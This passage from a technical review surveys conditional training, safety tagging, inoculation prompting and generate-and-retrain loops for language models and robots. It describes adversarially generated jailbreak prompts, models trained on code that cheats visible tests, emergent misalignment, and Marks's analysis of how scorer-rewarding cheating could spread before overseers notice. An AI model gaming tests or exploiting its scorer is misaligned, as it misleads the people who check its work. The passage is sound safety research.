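The sampling method makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers began every sample with the good token. For toxicity and personal information, they then set the probability of both control tokens to zero, so the model wrote its first sentence after the good token and all later sentences with no label. Training had left the token off a random 1% of sentences, so the model had seen unlabelled sentences, both good and bad in the usual proportions. By Bayes' rule, the later sentences should follow the ordinary distribution of text that comes after a good first sentence. If they stay polite, it is because polite sentences tend to follow polite ones. The samples had at most 128 tokens, which leaves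 room for only a few such sentences.

For Python, the researchers blocked only the bad token, so the model could write a good token before each line, which renewed the request. The researchers deleted these tokens afterwards.

### Results without a prompt

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same programs that had labelled the training text. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after standard training and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The worst samples were also less toxic, and the averages were still falling when training ended.

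An average of 0.0011 is about twice the threshold for a good sentence, but the typical sample may still have met the target. If nearly all of the 4,096 samples scored around 0.0005, two or three clearly toxic ones would be enough to produce this average. A bigger worry is that no second scorer checked the outputs, so a model that had learned to write insults the classifier misses would have scored just as well.

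Filtering was the strongest competitor, with the best score on Python style and the best or second-best on the other tasks. It would have had the same target as conditional training if both had used the same threshold, but the thresholds differed. The researchers filtered whole documents by their average score, kept about the best quarter, and trained the model on it four times. The comparison therefore changes the threshold and the unit of text as well as the method, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from bad text that is labeled as bad.

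Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression improved the scores only slightly, perhaps because of their settings. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the training signal from each sentence by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the score. With unlimited data and a perfect network, it would learn the tilted distribution, sentence by sentence. For the toxicity task, $\beta$ was 1 and $R$ is minus the probability of toxicity, so the weights run from 1 for a clean sentence down to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, for a certainly toxic one, which the model therefore still learns to imitate. For personal information, $\beta$ was 10. One email address in a sentence of 100 characters gives a score of −0.01 and a weight of 0.999, which is hardly different from standard training. Conditional training avoids this problem because the threshold puts the toxic sentence under a different label, however small the difference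 in score.

Korbak and colleagues measured general ability in several ways, including KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. They assumed that a capable model's predictions would resemble GPT-3's. When methods were compared on both this measure and the average score, conditional training was the only alternative on the frontier in all three tasks, meaning that no other method beat it on one measure without doing worse on the other.

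They also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Higher GLUE scores are better.

| | Toxicity models | Personal information models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood training | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
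| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Most of the differences in the right-hand column are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The score of 58.2 is remarkably low, given that a network with no pretraining scored 53.4. The model that scored 58.2 used batches 16 times as large as the standard model's, so it made far fewer updates on the same amount of text. That may have hurt it more than the reward weights did.

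Conditional training did less well on a test of writing working Python functions. Filtering and both weighted methods matched or beat it. Only filtering caught up with standard training, which it did when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Asking for tidy code doesn't necessarily make the code more likely to work.

The conditional models used a slightly narrower range of words across samples than the standard models, but they didn't repeat themselves much more within a sample. Some loss of variety is to be expected when conditioning on 5% of sentences, and this loss was much smaller than the collapse in variety that critics of reinforcement learning worry about.

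### Prompts that contradict the request

To test the models against hostile users, Korbak and colleagues had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to elicit bad text. They scored each prompt by how bad the model's replies were, showed InstructGPT some of the most effective ones, and asked for more like them. After ten rounds, the conditional models' average scores on toxicity and personal information were still up to ten times better than the standard models'. But their scores worsened with every round, so a more persistent attacker would have elicited worse text. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method for toxicity but the least robust for personal information.

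The most effective individual prompts are more interesting than the averages.

| | Standard training | Conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style violations | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Each number is the average badness of the text that followed the worst prompt found. On two of the three tasks, the conditional model's worst prompt produced a worse result than the standard model's. Some caution is needed with the Python figures because they include the violations in the prompt itself. The figures for personal information cover only the replies. The worst prompts on that task were lists of five email addresses.

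Bayes' rule may explain the failure. The researchers put the good token first, then the attacker's prompt, and let the model continue. But in training, the good token never came before a sentence in which the detector had found an email address. When the prompt already contains five addresses, no continuation can satisfy the request, and the formula gives 0/0, as it did for the request for a score of 4. The network has to extrapolate, and it apparently extrapolated from the list of addresses. A label that is common in the corpus as a whole can therefore be impossible to satisfy for a particular prompt.

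### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers usually train a model on unlabelled text first and introduce preferences later. Korbak and colleagues imitated this by training models the standard way on the first 50% or 90% of the data, then switching to conditional training for the rest.

| Conditional training on | Personal information score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All 3.32 billion tokens | 0.0013 |
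| The last 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| The last 330 million or so | 0.0023 |

Some passages in the paper give 300 or 330 million tokens for the last run, which fits the remaining tenth of the training budget. Another passage gives 3.3 billion, but that is the whole budget. There was also a clear gap on toxicity. The model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds of attack to reach a personal information score as bad as the one the model given labels later had after one round.

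Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behavior from the start is better than learning bad behavior and then unlearning it. That may be right, but the models that started late had two other disadvantages. They saw fewer labelled sentences, about a tenth as many in the shortest run. They also had to learn two new tokens, which reportedly made them noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shortest run. In the Bayesian account, all three models have the same target, and the order of training only affects how close they get to it with limited data.

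The study also does not show how conditional pretraining compares with reinforcement learning. The researchers tried KL-penalized reinforcement learning for the late stage but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in their experiments. Many laboratories have since made it work well on much larger models.

### Tags that flag harmful text

Labelling an entire corpus may not be necessary. Google added toxicity control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its main language model of 2023, and Korbak and colleagues cite good results from this.

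Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a related idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times the size of the earlier models. They used classifiers to rate web text for harmfulness, then inserted a special tag at random positions in only the harmful texts, until the tags made up 5% of each text's length. They also added a large amount of new text, including harmful passages rewritten with explanations, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and moral education.

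Here the label is something the model predicts and not something the user requests. If a text has no tags so far, the chance that a tag comes next is roughly

$$P(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The program uses this forecast while writing a reply. It keeps several unfinished versions, extends each by one token in various ways, drops the half with the highest tag probability, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

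Dropping half of the unfinished versions, whatever their actual probabilities, is sensible. Each token that passes without a tag is evidence that the text is safe. If a text starts with an even chance of being harmful, 100 tokens without a tag should lower that chance to about 0.6%, because a harmful text would get that far without a tag only six times in 1,000. A fixed alarm threshold would therefore go off less often as the reply grew longer. This problem doesn't affect a ranking, because all the unfinished versions have the same length and the same evidence in their favor. The method also never requires text the model can't produce, because it picks the safer half of what the model was going to write anyway.

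Maini and colleagues measured how often their models complied with harmful requests. After ordinary safety tuning, all the models almost always refused. Differences appeared after further training on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety even though it is unrelated.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
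| With harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With tags, and avoiding them in use | 8.4% |

The second row shows a problem with filtering. The model was trained only on safe text, so its distribution should resemble the base distribution conditioned on safety. But harmful requests hardly ever appear in such a corpus, and the model had no good examples of how to continue one. Labelling harmful text instead of removing it lets the model learn from it.

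The researchers also tried introducing the tags only during instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests. About 30% of harmful requests then succeeded, compared with about 8% when the tags were there in pretraining. A good part of this difference probably comes from the rewritten text, refusals and moral education rather than from the earlier tagging. Those additions lowered the rate to 20% by themselves, and the model tagged only during instruction tuning had standard pretraining, apparently without them.

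In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags and other additions at the beginning, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, the models read only safe text. When the program avoided the tag, the models with tags from the beginning were safest, both before and after the mathematics training. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% often worked better. No starting point reduced general ability much, and the models with the earliest start had the highest average on standard tests.

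Starting earlier also means training on more tagged text. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter in its own right, because safety didn't rise steadily with the amount of added data. This is a fair reply for ordinary sampling, but for tag avoidance the earliest start was usually the best, which the extra examples explain equally well. When attackers searched for nonsense strings that break a model's refusals, tag avoidance held up best in the models that had started late, which goes against both explanations.

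### Hundreds of labels in a separate channel

The email lists showed that the text of a prompt can override a request. Castillo and colleagues designed their model to prevent this. The model's 844 features also largely remove a restriction of using two control tokens, which is that a developer must decide before pretraining which quality matters.

The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into many components, each tending to respond to a recognizable topic or style. The researchers grouped 7,208 of these components into the 844 features. For every stretch of about 256 tokens, the model receives a list of some features that are present in the coming text and some that are absent. A separate network processes this list, and the part of the model that generates text can use the result but can't change it.

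Castillo and colleagues also spliced together pieces of different documents in the training data. This makes the preceding text less useful for predicting what comes next, so the model has more reason to rely on the list of features. After training, the model itself predicts the features of the next stretch of text and writes to match, and the user can shift those predictions towards a desired concept. In training, each feature is only present, absent or unmentioned, so there is no top score to overshoot.

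The researchers tested the main model, which has 3 billion parameters, by asking it to include a given concept in its answers. An attacker then tried to remove the concept, while keeping the answers fluent, by adding text to the instructions. One attacker was a language model that proposed and revised these additions. Another learned to write them by reinforcement learning.

The comparison includes graded labels like those in SteerLM (Dong and colleagues, 2023), which puts a list of attributes and their levels in the prompt. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an older open model of similar size, on conversations with such a list, using their own features as the attributes. They fine-tuned another copy on the same conversations with the concept described in ordinary words.

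| | Concept score kept under the first attacker | Concepts removed by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Separate channel | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Pythia, concept in words | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, graded list | 73% | 11 of 33 |

Before any attack, the graded list steered the model less strongly than the separate channel did, and the description in words steered it more strongly. Qwen2.5 is a far better model, but when steered with a prompt and without further training, it kept only 26% of its concept score under the first attacker. An instruction in the prompt is text like any other, so later text can override it.

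The 3-billion-parameter models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but Castillo and colleagues also trained two models with about 400 million parameters on the same data. After the attacks, the model with the separate channel still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the concept, while the other scored at most 0.83. However, attackers who could write directly into the model's internal layers removed most of the steering.

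Producing labels this detailed takes a lot of computing. Korbak and colleagues expected labelling to take little computing compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be a small model. Castillo and colleagues used 5 to 10% of their computing on labelling, and the share was that low only because they repeated 54 billion tokens of text to reach 500 billion. They estimate that labelling entirely fresh text would have taken about half as much computing as pretraining. They attribute their model's slightly lower score on a set of general tests, 0.317 compared with 0.338 for Pythia, to the repetition.

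No researcher in these studies asked a language model for a quality score higher than any in its training data. The graded list is the closest thing to a numerical request, but its levels specify how strongly a feature should appear rather than how good the text should be. The researchers also attacked each method at the strength that best balanced concept and fluency, which was not necessarily the highest.

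### Labelling bad behavior and dropping the label

In conditional training, the user supplies the good label. A newer technique, inoculation prompting, labels only the bad behavior, so the user doesn't need to supply a label. Two groups developed it independently and published their work in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half of them in Spanish and half in French. The model answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then trained a new model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of the Spanish examples only. When asked questions without that instruction, the new model reliably answered in French.

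Bayes' rule predicts this result. In the second dataset, every example without the instruction is in French, so a model that has learned the distribution of unlabelled examples should write French. The setup is the same as conditional training, except that the second label is missing.

Conditioning can't explain the result of another of their experiments. All the answers in the fine-tuning data were in Spanish and in capital letters, and an instruction to use Spanish came before every one. When the researchers removed the instruction, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. As with the request for 4, the data contained no examples of this case and so didn't determine the result, but this time the model extrapolated as the researchers wanted.

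Tan and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model instructed to speak Spanish already assigns Spanish a high probability, so the Spanish in the answer produces little error and training does little to change the model's general habits. The model still assigns the capitals a low probability, so it learns to produce them. Without the instruction, it behaves as it did before fine-tuning, except that it writes in capitals. That earlier behavior, which is missing from the fine-tuning data, comes from pretraining.

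Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this on a practical problem. They fine-tuned Qwen 2 (7 billion parameters) on programming solutions that cheat by returning the exact value that the visible test expects. They put an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" before each solution, and after fine-tuning they used the model without the instruction. Every solution in the data was a cheat, but with two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than before fine-tuning. It had presumably learned from the cheats how to follow a request and format code. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

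They had similar success with three other models. One learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was favorable, one learned from examples to agree with a user's answers, and one learned from persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit. Unlike conditional training, the method doesn't require anyone to sort the examples into good and bad. The developer only has to describe the unwanted behavior, but has to know in advance what it is. In tests on clean data, where the instruction wasn't needed, it did no significant harm to the skills the models were learning.

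The label also has to mean something to the model beforehand, unlike a new control token. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the bad behavior before fine-tuning and how well it later worked as an inoculation. Tan and colleagues showed the same thing by first teaching a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction at keeping Spanish out of the model's later responses. A parallel test with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

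This requirement can be hard to meet for seriously harmful behavior. Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers on other subjects. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this for three datasets, although the models still wrote insecure code. In the experiments in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), by contrast, such instructions often failed to bring out the bad behavior before fine-tuning, possibly because the original model refused to follow them. The best of ten rewordings was an instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

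Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In the experiment on agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs in two settings that the protection weakens with longer training.

The unwanted behavior remains in the model, as it does after conditional training. Korbak and colleagues' models tended to write toxic text when given the bad token. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked became more likely to misbehave on request, and one of them also complied more often with harmful instructions in general. Tan and colleagues could later get malicious answers with prompts that didn't ask for malice. A developer can make the behavior harder to elicit by deleting the bad token before releasing a model, but can't do the same with a plain English instruction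 because the model still has to understand the words.

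## Systems that generate, rescore and retrain

Developers who want better text than their corpus contains can have the model write new texts, then score them and train on the results. This can raise the highest score in the training data, so they don't have to request a score that no text has. Upside-down reinforcement learning worked this way from the start, and developers have since used the same loop for language models and for robots that fold laundry.

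### The loop

1. Train a model on scored texts.
2. Request the top label, or a score near the training maximum, and sample many new texts.
3. Score each new text and label it with the score it actually got.
4. Add the new texts to the data. If the labels are relative, such as "top fifth", work them out again.
5. Retrain the model and go back to step 2.

Suppose the base model writes some excellent text once in a million attempts. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly not include it. If the network learns the posterior exactly, a request for the top fifth makes that text five times as likely. If each round's samples replace the old data and the developer requests only the top fifth each time, four rounds make the text 625 times as likely, or about one in 1,600. A sample of 10,000 should then contain about six copies.

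The loop needs variation, because exact conditioning leaves a text with zero probability at zero. New texts can come only from what the model already sometimes writes, from the way the network generalizes, or from randomness that the developer adds. The loop also needs a scorer that gives better texts higher scores. If a text gets a high score only because of a flaw in the scorer, its probability also grows fivefold per round. A quantilizer can make a harmful text at most five times as likely in one round, so after $n$ rounds the limit is $5^n$ times.

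### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, ran this loop on GPT-2, mainly to make its continuations less toxic. They used 85,000 training prompts from a collection designed to provoke toxic text, and scored the continuations with Google's Perspective classifier. After each round of sampling, they sorted all the texts collected so far into five equal groups by score and gave each group its own control token. They trained the model on all five groups, then used the top group's token to generate the next samples. The top token therefore always marked the best-scoring fifth of the data, and the score required for it rose as the data improved.

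The training loss includes a KL penalty, but in the opposite direction from the one in KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Let $p_k$ be the distribution of the next token in group $k$, and $p$ the original model's distribution for the same opening. A short calculation shows that the loss is lowest at

$$q = \frac{p_k + \beta\, p}{1 + \beta}$$

With the default $\beta$ of 0.05, the target is a mixture of about 95% the group's distribution and 5% the original model's. The tilted distribution, by contrast, multiplies probabilities.

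The researchers tested the model on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and sampled 25 continuations of each. They compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they also ran with a KL penalty. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
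|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

The same classifier scored the text in both training and testing, so the human ratings are a useful check. On these prompts, people judged Quark's text less toxic than PPO's exactly as often as the reverse, but they more often found Quark's more fluent. On story-writing prompts, which were not part of training, they also preferred Quark on toxicity, judging its text less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO's in 8%.

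Lu and colleagues also changed one part of the loop at a time, which tells us more about why it works.

| Source of new samples | Groups used for training | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for the top group | All | 3.5% | 0.79 |
| Requests for random groups | All | 10.9% | 0.80 |
| The original GPT-2 | All | 18.3% | 0.78 |
| Requests for the top group | Top group only | 1.4% | 0.43 |

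In the third row, the model still learned the labels and received the top token when tested, but all its training texts came from the unchanged GPT-2. Sampling training texts from the improving model instead cut the remaining toxicity by about four fifths. Training on the top group alone reduced toxicity further, but it removed much of the text's variety and made it less fluent. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few texts in that group.

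Quark did less well at stopping GPT-2 from repeating itself. People gave higher overall ratings to unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, than to Quark (3.00 compared with 2.77), and they rated the combination of the two methods highest (3.87). Developers have less reason to train a model on scores when they can write a penalty for the fault directly into the training loss.

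### Written feedback in place of a score

A single score hides the reasons for it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of one response that is correct but redundant and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8. They therefore put the reviewer's written comments in front of the prompt during training. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and feedback $c$, the model learns

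$$p(y \mid x, c) \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

This is also, by construction, the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning with $\log p(c \mid x, y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. But reinforcement learning on that reward would require the probability that a reviewer writes exactly the words in $c$, which nobody can compute for a human reviewer. Conditional training needs only examples of what reviewers wrote.

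Written feedback also gives users a more promising way to ask for something new than a score of 11 does, because a new combination of familiar words still has a meaning. If some responses were described as "correct but long-winded" and others as "concise but wrong", a pretrained model may well understand a request for "correct and concise", even if no response earned that description. Luo and colleagues compare this to an image generator that can draw a banana surfing on the ocean. Their experiments didn't test new combinations, though, because the requests came from a pool of favorable comments that reviewers had already written.

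The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and general reasoning, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the reviewer. The first stage used a fixed set of responses, one correct and one incorrect for each problem. In the second stage, they conditioned the model on favorable feedback, sampled responses, obtained new comments on them and retrained the model. They compared this method with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. GRPO used scores from the same reviewer.

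| | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Conditioning on feedback, fixed responses | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Conditioning on feedback, with the loop | 38.7% | 47.8% |
| GRPO from the base model | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct responses, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |

On the fixed responses, conditioning did slightly worse than discarding the wrong answers. The loop produced most of the improvement in mathematics, and the final result effectively ties the best reinforcement learning run in each column.

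The model had clearly learned to match its answers to the requested comments. On one set of mathematics problems, it got 68.5% right when the requested feedback was favorable and 17.1% when it was "incoherent and incomplete". The base model got 63.8% right, so training on wrong answers didn't stop the model from giving right ones. GRPO's responses eventually got higher scores from the reviewer without being more accurate, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that their own method exploits the reviewer less. They may be right, since GRPO trains directly on those scores, but a reviewer might also give higher scores to clearer writing even if it's no more accurate.

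When the favorable comments used as requests included praise for concise answers, responses became shorter and shorter and training became unstable. Short answers probably earned praise for concision, so the next model associated that praise with even shorter answers. The problem disappeared when the researchers removed comments about length from the requests. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a model trained on critiques may also learn to follow them even when they are mistaken.

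### When the samples contain nothing better

GPT-2 already wrote plenty of harmless text, and the Qwen model already solved a quarter of the problems. The loop has far fewer good examples to train on when the starting data are poor.

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, applied this loop to simulated robots. After training the agent offline, they condition it on twice an expert's return, run an episode, and relabel the episode with the return it actually achieved. The new episode then replaces the oldest one stored. Training also requires a minimum average randomness in the agent's actions so that it keeps exploring. Without relabelling, the agent soon stopped improving. Conditioning on a percentile of past returns worked less well than always using twice the expert's return.

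After 200,000 steps of practice, the agent trained on episodes from a mediocre Hopper had improved from 67 to 98, where 100 is an expert's score. The average gain over eight datasets was only about 6 points, and most of it came from that one case. The fine-tuned Hopper also became much less sensitive to the requested return, earning nearly the same amount unless the request was very low or extremely high. By then most of the stored episodes presumably had similar returns, so the agent had few recent examples of much higher or lower ones.

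*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) explains why poor data can leave the loop stuck. In its example, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 when the number is 0, and falls to 0 at one end of the range and −1 at the other. All the recorded choices are close to the ends. An agent asked for a reward of 1 has no example to follow, and it mostly learns more about the ends from its relabelled attempts. An agent that estimates the reward for each number can work out which direction is better and move that way. In the paper's tests, the second kind of agent quickly found the peak, but the online decision transformer, which is the first kind, didn't.

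They also use the return-coverage theorem to show that the guarantee weakens rapidly as the requested return moves above the data. The theorem doesn't support their further claim that the actual return must then fall, because it gives only an upper bound on the shortfall. But the problem does occur in practice. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) started three simulated robots from episodes of random actions.

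| Method of fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Online decision transformer | 20 |
| The same, with estimated values as well | 82 |
| PPO without relabelling | 108 |

The last method needed between several times and tens of times as much practice in the simulator. It also could not use relabelling, because PPO compares how likely an action is under the new policy with how likely it was when the agent chose it. If the agent chose the action in response to a request for 7,200 and the program relabels the request as 1,000, the comparison uses a probability the agent never acted on, and training becomes unstable.

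### Robots that retrain on their own attempts

On a real robot, thousands of extra attempts are expensive, so learning from old data matters more. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), at the company Physical Intelligence, used the loop to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, then practiced individual tasks.

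During practice, people mark each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take over the controls to correct a mistake. The program subtracts 1 for every time step and a large amount for a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the remaining total from the images and the instruction. For a successful attempt, this is just minus the number of steps left. If an action begins at time $t$, its advantage is estimated as

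$$A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step, $V$ is the value function and $o_t$ is what the robot observes. If the robot was 500 steps from finishing and 50 steps later is 430 steps from finishing, the advantage is +20, because it gained 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. A fumble gives a negative advantage. The program compares the result with a threshold for that task and writes "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in front of the action. Human corrections always count as positive.

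With $I$ for the positive label and $\pi$ for the policy that produced the data, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid o, I)}{\pi(a \mid o)} = \frac{p(I \mid o, a)}{p(I \mid o)}$$

Conditioning on the positive label $I$ multiplies an action's probability by $p(I \mid o, a)/p(I \mid o)$, so actions that earn the label more often than average become more likely. Raising this ratio to a guidance weight $w$ and multiplying by $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives the improved policy from Frans and colleagues' work on guidance. For $w = 1$ this is $\pi(a \mid o, I)$, so the robot can use the improved policy by always conditioning on the positive label. The value function is needed only to label the data. Amin and colleagues mostly kept $w$ at 1 and made the threshold for a positive label stricter when they wanted a stronger effect, because large weights can push a robot towards extreme movements.

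The label "positive" always appears in the training data, and the standard for earning it can rise as the value function learns from better attempts. The label also compares an action with what was likely from the same situation, so starting with an easy shirt doesn't by itself earn a robot a positive label. But $\pi$ is a mixture of human demonstrators and every earlier version of the robot, so the theory guarantees improvement only over that mixture, which may be worse than the latest robot.

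The researchers compared the final robots with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Change in throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | Up 50% over two rounds | Over 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | More than doubled | Failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | More than doubled | Over 90%, failures about halved |
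| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | Doubled after two rounds | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

Box assembly got slower after the first round, then improved in the second. Each round included 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human corrections, so the gain can't all be credited to the labels. The T-shirt robots improved without corrections, using 300 attempts per round. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, also without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

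Amin and colleagues also trained models on the same T-shirt data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates every action but gives better ones more weight. Both had far lower throughput than the conditioned model and struggled to improve on the demonstrations. Weighted regression succeeded fairly often but worked slowly. Using the same fixed data put PPO at a disadvantage, because it normally learns from fresh attempts by its latest policy. PPO also had to use approximate probabilities, since the way the model generates movements doesn't provide exact ones. The ranking was reversed in Luo and Zhu's experiments with simulated robots, where new attempts were easy to collect. Conditioning looks like the better choice when new attempts are hard to collect and the data are old or mixed.

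The company also says its robots made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes used for packaging in a factory. These accounts suggest the system is useful outside the laboratory, but they include no comparison with another method and no failure rate for the long runs.

People still have to judge the robot's practice attempts and reset the scene. Amin and colleagues also describe the exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robot follows its current policy with some randomness. That is adequate when demonstrations have taught it a reasonable approach, but it would do little to help the agent whose examples all lie at the wrong ends.

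### Wrong labels and ignored labels

This loop can work less well in every round if the program labels actions wrongly or the network learns to ignore the labels. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied both errors in *ALIGN*. They trained robot arms to stack bowls and to hang a key on a hook. For each task, they used 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 with deliberate mistakes and retries.

The $\pi^*_{0.6}$ method labels an action by estimating progress at two moments, subtracting, and applying a threshold, so small errors in either estimate can flip the label. Wang and colleagues instead trained a network to predict directly from two images whether the later one shows clearly more progress. On the bowl task, the network identified 79% of the useful actions, compared with 71% for the older method, with almost the same precision. The improvement on the key task was smaller.

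ALIGN also changes how the label reaches the part of the network that generates movements. A written label has to pass through the language part first, which may weaken its effect. ALIGN instead uses the label to adjust the strength of the signals in every layer of the movement network, much as the requested return multiplied signals in reward-conditioned policies in 2019.

| Labels | How the label enters | Bowls | Key |
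|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitate everything | | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| $\pi^*_{0.6}$ style | As text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Best earlier method tested | As text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Direct prediction | As text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Direct prediction (ALIGN) | In every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so the last two rows differ by only six successes for the bowls and five for the key. Wang and colleagues accept that their results don't establish a separate benefit for each change. They also trained once on fixed data, with their own version of the older labelling method, so they didn't test the full $\pi^*_{0.6}$ system. The bowl results do show that labels can add little, since the robot trained with $\pi^*_{0.6}$-style labels did no better than one that imitated everything.

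### How fast would a bad habit spread?

A loop that amplifies high-scoring behavior will also amplify any cheating the scorer rewards. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks argues that this would happen slowly enough for people to step in, because the model imitates typical behavior at the requested score, and a newly discovered way to cheat isn't typical yet.

Marks gives an example with 10,000 stored episodes and a request for the top 5%. One episode earns a huge reward by cheating. The other 499 episodes in the top 5% are honest, so a model that always cheated would predict them very badly. The next model should cheat only slightly more often.

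If we assume that learning is exact, that each round replaces all 10,000 episodes and that every cheat reaches the top 5%, the next model cheats once in 500 episodes, which gives 20 cheats. Those make up 4% of the new top group, so the following round has 400 cheats, and the one after that has 8,000. Someone who read 100 random episodes per round would probably miss the cheating when there were 20 cases but would expect to see four when there were 400, which leaves one round to act before most episodes are cheats.

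The argument depends on requesting a percentile. Requesting the training maximum or using exponential weights could make the next model cheat almost every time, as with the mis-scored text in the discussion of extreme scores.

Marks suggests that people could punish the first attempts at cheating, or that half of the training data could always be human demonstrations. In the example above, the second measure would reduce the growth in cheating per round from twentyfold to tenfold. Cheating would still grow, and once cheats filled the top 5% of the combined data, a request for the top 5% would produce only cheats.

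Marks calls much of the reasoning suggestive and lists several doubts. An unfamiliar situation might suddenly bring out new behavior. The network might represent human behavior in a strange way, so that a small internal change produces behavior people wouldn't expect. Cheating might differ from honest work in only a few actions, and so could quickly become common. And imitation gives no protection against a model that has developed its own goals and hides them.

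A commenter objected that one episode could be enough for a capable model, which might understand the trick at once and revise its idea of a top score. Marks replied that the program calculates the percentile from the stored episodes, and that the model learns to imitate past episodes with the requested return rather than to find the surest way of getting it. That is a good answer for an exactly trained model, but it's less convincing for a large pretrained one, which may already know a lot about cheating and generalize from a single example.

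Marks proposed tests in simple grid worlds, in text summarization with a fixed reward model, and in the Atari game Qbert, which has a bug that gives unlimited points. The post includes no results from these tests, and none of the teams above measured how quickly an unwanted strategy spread. The closest case is Luo and colleagues' experiment, where answers shortened over dozens of training steps, slowly enough for someone watching the average length to notice, but length is much easier to monitor than deception.
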